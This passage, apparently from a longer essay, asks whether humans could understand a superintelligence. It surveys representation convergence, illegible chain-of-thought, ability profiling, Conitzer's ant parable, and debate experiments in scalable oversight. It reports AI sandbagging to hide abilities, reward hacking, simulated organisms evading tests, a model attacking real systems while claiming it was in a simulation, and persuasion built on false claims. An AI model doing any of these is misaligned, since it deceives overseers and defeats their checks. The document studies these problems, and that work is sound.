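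Machines with unusual senses are a plausible source of concepts that need new words. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which detect chemicals by how a set of gas sensors responds over time. A network trained on those signals may separate smells in ways that no human nose can. As with a bat's sonar, people might explain how the network tells two vapours apart without ever smelling the difference.

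### Whether models arrive at the same concepts

If separately trained models kept arriving at the same concepts, those concepts might reflect how the world is organised. People live in the same world, so they would be more likely to share the concepts or be able to learn them. In 2024 Huh and others proposed that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

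To test this, researchers give two models the same items and compare how each model arranges them. They can't compare the models' activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the numbers have no common meaning. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all the pairs of items. Another checks whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Two people drawing maps of Europe from memory might both put Belgium next to the Netherlands but disagree badly about how far away Portugal is. Their maps would score higher on the second measure than on the first.

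*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are more sceptical. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, they found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. After they corrected for the scores expected by chance, the rise in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about nearest neighbours.

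The correction is now disputed too. Researchers often compare many layers of two models and keep the highest score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting this score can itself make the trend disappear, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

Models may also resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between trained models therefore can't be evidence of anything they learned about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the apparent agreement is spurious correlation.

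Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), almost any two models match on a limited set of items if the standard is loose enough, but a match between models of different sizes is practically impossible if it is very strict. The best-supported result so far, the agreement about nearest neighbours, is fairly modest.

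Even complete convergence between models wouldn't show that people could understand the concepts they share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could share a distinction that no human makes. Conversely, a concept found in only one model might be easy to explain.

### Written reasoning that people cannot read

Before they answer, many recent models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. People can read this text without interpreting the model's activations, though some of it has become hard to follow.

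*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several examples of language model text that is hard to read. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek penalised the mixing, the text became more readable but the model performed worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a stranger passage when it was tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The passage contains the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", along with stray punctuation, followed by a statement that the final steps of some code come next.

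Sullivan and Koller trace the problem to how models learn to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples, including the reasoning in them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it produces its own reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is correct, regardless of how the reasoning reads. They prove that imitation limits how far a model's language can drift from human language and that this kind of reinforcement learning does not.

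In the experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn something new, but not when training brought out an ability they already had. Training the same model twice on the same data also produced two different ways of writing. If the styles diverge far enough, one model may not be able to read another's reasoning, so using AI to check AI might not solve the problem.

A third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can receive. Sullivan and Koller conclude that training at the frontier can't make reasoning easier to monitor without making models perform worse. The theorem is less alarming than this suggests, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people add up a bill correctly 99 times in 100. By this measure, a model that gets it right every time has drifted infinitely far from human language, even if it shows its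 working in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't require the reasoning to change, but they argue that on problems people usually get wrong, correct answers after humanlike reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. That is possible, but a model could also reach those answers by using ordinary words to make a better argument. DeepSeek's experience is more direct evidence that making reasoning readable can reduce performance, though it is only one case and concerns switching languages, which bilingual people also do.

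*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a small study in which some models trained on mathematics problems became very accurate while writing nonsensical tokens in their reasoning. This happened especially in models whose training involved more random word choice.

In a larger study, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models unfinished pieces of reasoning by stronger ones and checked how well they could complete the task. They used 84,000 pieces from 12 models. The reasoning of the best-performing models helped the weaker ones least. That reasoning may still have made sense, since a beginner can also struggle to follow an expert who skips obvious steps. The study didn't test human readers either, but it suggests that a model can improve at solving problems while its reasoning becomes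 less useful to anyone less capable.

Text that people can't read can still express familiar ideas. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and others, who had models compress ordinary text into a form that models could still read but people couldn't. The content was originally in human language, so only the notation was strange. A milder example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. It is written in a style that users of Anthropic's models have nicknamed Claudish.

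Readable reasoning can also mislead. William Merrill, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of tests in which its models had attacked real computer systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic first treated the written reasoning as a guide to what the model believed, but later warned against doing so. Readers understood the sentences and the concept of a simulation, but couldn't tell whether the model's activations represented the situation in the same way.

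## Measuring intelligence on many scales

People can learn a lot about a mind by giving it many different tasks and recording which ones it gets right, without reading its activations or written reasoning. Psychologists have studied people this way for over a century, and several groups of researchers now do it with AI. The result is an ability profile, which shows a mind's level on each of many abilities instead of one overall score.

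Ability profiles give new support to an objection Hanson made in 1998. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they lack one ability, abstract thought, and not because they rank too low in general. If he was right, whether humans could understand a superintelligence depends less on how far ahead it is than on which abilities understanding it requires and whether humans have them.

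### No ladder of minds

Kevin Kelly, who was interviewing Vinge in 1995 when Vinge said "completely unknowable", argued against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures for different kinds of animal thinking, but no single measure for all of them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to think differently from people, much as aeroplanes fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping like birds.

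Kelly also thinks that no single machine will beat people at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. This argument is weaker for software. Trade-offs limit what a machine of a given size can do, but people can build a bigger one. A large enough computer could run the best chess, Go and translation programs side by side without making any of them worse.

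Even if intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, some minds might be beyond human understanding. Kelly lists about two dozen kinds of mind that people might one day build, including one that uses quantum computing and whose logic "is not understandable to us".

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against a single scale. They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, so calculating a single score requires deciding how much each one counts. Different reasonable weightings could give the same system very different scores. It is also unclear which abilities belong on the scale. Picking out objects in a cluttered room, for example, takes very complex processing but may have little in common with solving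 word puzzles.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a *strange intelligence*, which outperforms people at some tasks and makes mistakes at others that hardly any person would make. If so, a system that fails at something obvious may still be very capable overall. We can also infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high score on an IQ test. Such scores may go along with other abilities in people, but they need not in machines.

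The goldfish comparison ranks minds on a single scale, and AI is too strange to fit on one. This weakens the comparison, but it also makes AI harder to judge by analogy with people. The users who expected a language model to get easy questions right after it had solved hard ones were judging it as they would a person, when they needed measurements of what it could do.

### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ as a measure of how people differ, but he thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In 2022 he debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange on his blog as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a number called *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker accepts *g*, so Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin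 had asked why it shouldn't make sense to talk about levels of *g* far above any human's.

Pinker replied that *g* is like a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. A car with a more powerful engine may well have better suspension and a better sound system, so one rating can summarise all three. But nobody can learn how an engine works from the rating, or build a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher rating. Pinker added that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when short programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

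He also compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology rather than a single thing called "superpower".

Aaronson answered that people would recognise a superintelligence if they met one. He suggested a machine that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He saw no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit of intelligence, since they have to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device that most people now own, which can be used to play music, write documents, order food and do difficult calculations. It would have sounded to the sceptic like a bundle of unrelated superpowers.

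Aaronson has the stronger argument about whether a superintelligence is possible. Pinker relied partly on AI's difficulty with driving, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Although the two men were not debating whether people could understand a superintelligence, Pinker's car rating is still a useful warning on that question, because someone who knows only that a machine has a much higher rating than they do knows very little about the machine.

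### Rating questions and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, a system that measures the questions as well as the models. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

They rate each question on 18 scales for how much it demands of whoever answers it. Eleven of the scales are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and mindreading. Five are for areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which can make a question harder without requiring more skill. For example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but takes no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number measures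 how hard the answer is to guess. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each demand gets a level from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or more". In one puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that working out where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for mindreading and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

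The levels are supposed to reflect how few people can answer a question. A question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it, but a random group of 100 does not. That means between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer it. At level 4, between 0.03% and 0.3% can. The researchers call this a rule of thumb, and the marble puzzle, which most five-year-olds can solve, shows how loosely they apply it.

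Rating questions by hand is slow, so the researchers wrote a guide to each scale, with three sample questions for every level, and had the language model GPT-4o apply it. The model rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests of AI, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale and discussed their larger disagreements. The average agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

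The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, they used only questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level. They plotted how often the model succeeded at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3, so it should get more than half of the level-4 questions right and fewer than half of the level-5 ones.

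An ability is more stable than a test score. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If someone added 500 copies of each level-5 question to the test, the score would fall below 40%. Llama's ability would still be 4.3, because it would succeed as often as before at each level. A model's ability also doesn't depend on how other models perform, whereas a person's IQ is measured relative to other people.

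### An example with three abilities

Suppose a hospital is considering a language model for two jobs. One is working out drug doses, and the other is deciding how to break bad news to patients. These are made-up levels for three of the abilities:

| | Medical knowledge | Quantitative reasoning | Mindreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Demand of working out a dose | 3 | 2 | 0 |
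| Demand of breaking bad news | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the simplest of their prediction methods, Zhou and colleagues first work out a separate chance of success for each ability. If the model's ability is *a* and the task's demand is *d*, the chance is

1 / (1 + e<sup>*d* − *a*</sup>)

This is the Elo formula with different units and the task in place of the opponent. The chance of success is 50% when the ability equals the demand, 73% when the ability is one level higher, 88% when two levels higher, and 12% when two levels lower.

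They then combine the separate chances. One option they tried is the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For the dose, 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 is about 0.47, and the cube root is 0.78. For the bad news, 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 is about 0.09, and the cube root is 0.45. The model should therefore do better at the dose.

The profile also shows which ability limits the model's performance. Raising its medical knowledge from 4 to 6 would increase its chance of succeeding with the bad news only from 45% to 47%, while raising its mindreading from 2 to 4 would increase it to 73%. The hospital can learn this without knowing anything about the model's network.

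When the researchers applied this formula to all 18 abilities and the guessing number, its estimates of a model's chance of success differed from the actual success rates by about 21 percentage points on average. It was better at ranking questions by how likely a model was to get them right.

### How well the scales predict success

For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each language model, using the 19 ratings of each question as input. They could test such a program on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The share of pairs in which the program gives the question the model got right a higher chance of success is called AUROC. A program that guesses will score about half.

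The programs put 84% of pairs in the right order on questions similar to those they had trained on, 81% on types of task they had not trained on, and 75% on entirely new tests. For comparison, the researchers trained a language model to make the same predictions from the wording of each question. It also got 84% on familiar questions but only 69% on new tests. Training it took 300 hours, while the small program took four seconds.

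Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the study, 88% is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar questions, not the share of predictions that were correct. On entirely new tests, the AUROC is 83%.

Mental abilities and knowledge account for only part of this success. Predictions based only on how unusual a question was, how long it took and how easy its answer was to guess still scored 74% on familiar questions and 64% on new tests. Predictions based on all the ratings except those three scored 83% and 73%. So the abilities do help, but a program can predict a fair amount without information about the kind of thinking a question requires.

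The predictions were also less reliable for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of all the questions right, AUROC fell from 85% on familiar questions to 71% on new tests. The researchers attributed this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. A model's limits can be located only if it sometimes fails. If a superintelligence answered everything correctly, testers would learn that its abilities exceeded the level of the hardest question, but not by how much.

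The scales have also helped make testing cheaper. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions.

### Comparing AI with an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They profile AI systems using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of test results and which divides human thinking into broad abilities. They test ten of these, including mathematics, working memory and hearing, and weight each at 10% of the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken both.

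Adding up the scores brings back the problem of how to weight them. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing new long-term memories. It gets the same nine points for speed as it would if it could remember what happened yesterday. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth would get the same total as one with 90% on all ten, even though the two would be easy to tell apart in use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition as requiring a match on every ability, so a high total would not be enough.

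Zhou and colleagues doubt that human categories suit machines so well, and they leave out working memory and processing speed because these reveal little about an AI. The bigger difference for a superintelligence is that Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit, while Hendrycks and colleagues' scale stops at 100%. A well-educated adult should already reach that score, so the scale could not show how a superintelligence differed from its users.

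### Whether one factor explains most of a profile

Defenders of a single ranking can reply that abilities tend to rise and fall together. If one hidden factor accounted for nearly all of a profile, the other scales would add little, and a single ranking would be reasonable. Researchers look for such factors by analysing how strongly scores on different tests correlate.

Zhou and colleagues describe two attempts to do this with language models. Burnell and others found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found only one. Zhou and colleagues think the results differ because the two teams tested different models. Their own results suggest that the 19 ratings overlap a good deal, since six of them gave an AUROC of 78% on new tasks, compared with 81% for all 19.

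So there probably is some general factor among language models, and Kelly went too far in calling "smarter" meaningless. But how large the factor looks depends on what researchers compare. Language models tend to improve at many things at once when companies make them bigger and train them for longer. If researchers added a pocket calculator, a chess program and a squirrel to the comparison, the factor would look much smaller.

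The general factor also gives little support to the goldfish comparison. In people, *g* measures differences between individuals who nearly all have language and abstract thought. The gap between a goldfish and a person is not a difference of this kind, and the gap between a person and a superintelligence may not be either.

If a single mechanism produced all of a superintelligence's abilities, people might even find the system easier to understand. Aaronson's nineteenth-century sceptic was wrong because music players, word processors and calculators are all programs running on the same general-purpose machine, and first-year students learn how that machine works.

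### A system ahead on every scale

If a superintelligence scored higher than humans on every scale, its total would be higher whatever weights people chose, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem would not arise. Everyone could rank the machine against a person, even though nobody can rank a parrot against an octopus. The many-abilities reply is therefore wrong if it means that no mind could be above the human one.

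The goldfish comparison works better as a claim about what understanding demands. Following an explanation is a task with its own demands for verbal comprehension, logic and knowledge. Whether a person can do it depends on those demands and the person's abilities, and the author's intelligence makes no direct difference. A physicist at level 7 can write a page about the tides that demands only level 2, and a better physicist might write an easier page. A goldfish cannot follow the easiest page because it has no verbal comprehension at all.

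Zhou and colleagues didn't apply their scales to this question, but it calls for the same comparison they make, between abilities and demands. Here that means comparing the readers' abilities with the demands of the explanation, whereas Son's factor of 10,000 compares the AI with its readers. Some of a superintelligence's plans may still have no easy explanation. If a plan depends on many variables that all interact, like the graphs that Halford's academics couldn't interpret, even a very good teacher might not be able to explain it simply enough for people to understand.

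### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Zhou and colleagues used questions written by people who already knew the answers. Each question's level also depends on how many people can answer it. At level 10, it would take a group of 10 billion people to find one who could, and the world has only a little over 8 billion. The researchers plan to add a second guide for levels 5 to 10 and above, but the highest levels will have to be based on something other than human success rates.

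Missing scales are a more serious problem than short ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people cannot detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. If dolphins designed an intelligence test, it might well include echolocation and leave out reading. Similarly, an AI might have an ability no human has, and human testers might never think to include a scale for that ability.

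Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their list is final. People can discover abilities they lack themselves, as Griffin did with echolocation. If an AI kept succeeding at tasks it should have failed according to its profile, researchers would know that a scale was missing, provided they could tell that it had succeeded.

The AI could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could use their published scales to choose which questions its model should get wrong, giving a very capable model a modest but believable profile. A superintelligence could presumably do the same to hide an ability.

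Even an accurate profile of what a system can do leaves out what it tends to do. Two equally capable surgeons may differ in how readily they operate. One of Zhou's co-authors hopes to extend the scales to such tendencies, which the post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls propensities. Bostrom's argument that people could foresee the direction of events requires knowledge of a system's propensities.

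### From how well to how

A profile shows how well a mind performs but not what method it uses. Two children may both get every question on the ten times table right, one by memory and the other by adding a zero. Their scores would differ only on a question outside the table, such as 10 × 347, which the first child hasn't memorized.

Ability scales therefore help most with one part of *unpredictability*. Like Elo ratings, they predict results but not moves, and they also show where a strong system is likely to fail. They do little about *opacity*, because they show which ability is too weak for a task but not what happens inside the network. They reduce *practical incomprehension* a little by letting people study a mind one ability at a time. They are not evidence against *cognitive closure*, because human testers can only write scales for abilities they have some concept of. Hanson's argument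 addresses closure, but it depends on human abstract thought being general enough, which no profile of an AI could show.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has tried to say something about how a superintelligence would think, as well as how well. She coined the term "savant" for AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper builds on her work. In an essay about alien minds, she considers superintelligences that their makers modelled on biological brains. Cognitive scientists know a fair amount about how brains work, so she argues that they could make some reasonable guesses about such a machine:

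- The wiring of its makers' brains would offer clues to how it thinks.
- It might recognise an object from any angle, as people do, by representing the object in a way that doesn't depend on the point of view.
- Its thoughts would probably have parts that it can recombine, as the words in "dog bites man" can also make "man bites dog".
- It might have a global workspace, where information from many specialised processes becomes available to all the others.
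- People could study it by functional decomposition, which means explaining a complicated ability by simpler ones that work together.

Biologists use functional decomposition to explain digestion when they describe what the teeth, stomach and intestines each contribute. This method goes further than an ability profile because it explains how the parts produce the result. Of the parts of Schneider's argument, it depends least on brains, since engineers also use it on engines and accountants use it on companies.

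Another of her guesses has some support. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space, the small part of a language model's activity that the model can readily put into words, as a global workspace. Nobody copied it from a brain, which suggests that some ways of organising a mind may be useful enough to appear more than once. But the model learned from human writing, so it is hardly an independent case.

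Schneider concedes that a superintelligence could improve itself until it no longer resembled the brains it came from. Knowing how those brains are wired would then do little to help people understand it. They could still try functional decomposition, but that works best when each part has a job they can study separately. Engineers design systems with separate parts partly so that other engineers can repair them. A machine that redesigned itself only to perform better might not keep its parts separate.

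## What incomprehension would mean for AI risk: ants instructing people

People who cannot understand how a superintelligence thinks might still hope to tell it what to do. Researchers call the task of getting an AI to do what people want *alignment*, and they often ask whether the AI would obey. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that it would, but argues that human instructions might not fit the options a superintelligence has, because it would probably have some that no human could have imagined. No human can give an example of such an option, so he illustrates the problem by imagining humans who faithfully serve ants.

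### Seven ways to serve an ant colony

Conitzer writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, even where people would see a better way to look after the ants. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. When a disease arrives, they don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond the tasks ants understand.

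In the second memoir, the humans are allowed to act more freely, and killing an anteater beside a colony gives them great satisfaction. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop each one next to a colony, and spear it, usually before it has eaten many ants. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers never intended. Human designers can often see afterwards what they should have ruled out, but the ants can't, because nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is.

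The next three memoirs restrict the humans in different ways, and in each a fungus wipes out many colonies. In one, the humans may study anything in their spare time but may act only by doing their usual jobs. They identify the fungus but cannot use the discovery, and they have more spare time as the colonies die. In another, they may only pass on information, as in proposals for an AI that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain what an infection is. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal.

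In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, but they may never take an ant into space, even if the ants might have liked it there. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would have to be very different from real ants.

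The humans never disobey, but the ants still have trouble because the antifungal and the anteater farm are equally foreign to them. If they forbid everything they can't understand, they lose the antifungal, and if they allow things they can't understand, they may get the farm.

### Asking for a result without knowing the means

People can give more general instructions than ants can. A patient can ask a doctor for whatever will cure an infection without having heard of the drug, because "cure" describes a result and leaves the method open. People can also act on advice before they know why it works. In 1377 the port of Ragusa began making travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering, more than five centuries before anyone identified the plague bacterium. Its officials could have followed advice about rats too.

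Asking for a result helps less against the farms. Someone who asks for a cure also wants many other things left alone, and cannot list the side effects of methods they have never imagined. Unlike the ants, they could ask the AI to describe the side effects first. The answer would help only if it were honest and people could understand the effects in terms of things they care about.

Conitzer considers the reply that a superintelligence might not be so far ahead of people that they couldn't weigh in on its decisions, given a lot of study and help. He finds this fairly plausible if language and culture let people keep learning, but he sees no good reason to be confident that they could understand everything important. He cites quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive explanation after a century. This example shows only psychological closure, and people instructing an AI would need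 a usable theory more than an intuitive one.

### Options that overseers would never consider

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises a related worry that doesn't depend on the comparison with ants. Engineers can make bridges and aircraft reliable partly because they understand the physics and design each part to suit it. AI developers, by contrast, choose a network's general design and how to train it, then have to experiment on the result to find out what it can do. Interpretability research may improve their understanding, but Carlsmith thinks the basic difficulty might remain even if people understood the mechanism, because an agent far more capable than its overseers may consider many options that they never would.

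This argument doesn't require cognitive closure. The overseers might understand the option at once if somebody pointed it out, but they would have failed to test for it.

An overseer can miss an option available to the other side even when that side has almost no intelligence. Carlsmith repeats a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. Ofria then randomised the test to make it harder to detect. The organisms evolved to perform certain tasks only some of the time, which let them pass some of the tests and copy themselves quickly afterwards. Ofria could understand each trick once he had seen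 it.

### Where people are better placed than ants

Conitzer concedes that AI is "of our own creation", while humans and ants both evolved. He thinks this difference doesn't matter to his question of what successful alignment would look like, however it was achieved. It matters more to whether people could achieve it. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces AI, though he adds that this control may not be enough.

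People can choose what to train an AI on, test earlier versions and decline to release one they dislike. They would lose some of this advantage if AI systems did more of the building. Conitzer considers an AI that isn't superintelligent but can build one that is. People might ask it for help with alignment, but he expects it would know about as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence.

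AI also learns from human writing, so it starts with many human concepts. The humans in the memoirs have to work out what ants want from the outside, while a language model that reads "keep us healthy" has already read a vast amount about health. This advantage could weaken as models learn more from trial and error and less from people. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and Sullivan and Koller showed that a model's written language can drift when only its final answers earn a reward. But an AI that gains new concepts doesn't have to lose the old ones, just as a doctor who has studied pharmacology still knows what a stomach ache is.

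As models improve, they should get better at answering questions in human language. But people may get worse at telling whether the answers are true, since more of them will be about things no person knows. An AI may also be able to talk people into things, which a human can't do to an ant.

### Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger adviser

In one proposed safeguard, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

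In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not, though a tool showed the judges which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser and 60% with no help. The figures for language-model judges were 76%, 54% and 48%. The model judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a single adviser more persuasive.

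These judges lacked a text, which is a much smaller handicap than an ant would have in instructing people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found that debate beat a single adviser, but noted that the adviser is easy to beat because it is wrong half the time. Judges who saw a debate did not do significantly better than judges who answered alone without seeing the article.

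People also bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by about seven points, while a single adviser made little difference on average because large effects in both directions offset each other. People who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but people who started out right kept their answer only 49% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

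*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and let the judges see everything the debaters relied on. The 507 participants, about a hundred in each experiment, judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or merely supported research. About half began with a false belief about the wider topic, which helps explain why one group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

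| What people judged | Without or before help → after debate | Without or before help → after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Stories they had not read | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Claims about COVID-19 | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The gain in the last row is statistically significant, but people still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't help.

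Debate was less reliable when the judges were language models. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the variation. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and another criticises the answer. This helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony rather than check it. Elasky and colleagues also describe earlier work by Engels and others, in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

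A judge who makes mistakes can still be useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation with an AI as a series of checks, each of which might pass a false claim or go wrong because the person carries it out badly. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of passing a false claim and the person has a 5% chance of carrying it out badly. A false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But the checks are not independent if the AI is causing the mistakes, and the paper notes that in earlier experiments many people went wrong because a single adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

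### Persuading people and explaining things to them

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is when no rival persuader argues against it. People rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 12.9. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more.

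The AI seems to have won by saying more. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People's suspicion that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

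These results don't contradict the debate experiments, because Hackenburg and colleagues' AI had no opponent, like the single adviser. But they do suggest that debates need length limits. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words in all, and Carro and colleagues asked for no more than 100 words per turn.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without such a limit. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to a weaker model's verdicts. With no critic, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, and its accuracy eventually fell while its reward rose. Adding a critic, trained to argue that each answer was wrong, kept the weaker model's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by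 writing very long criticisms. The researchers had to cap these at 150 words or fewer, which may also have kept the critic from explaining itself clearly.

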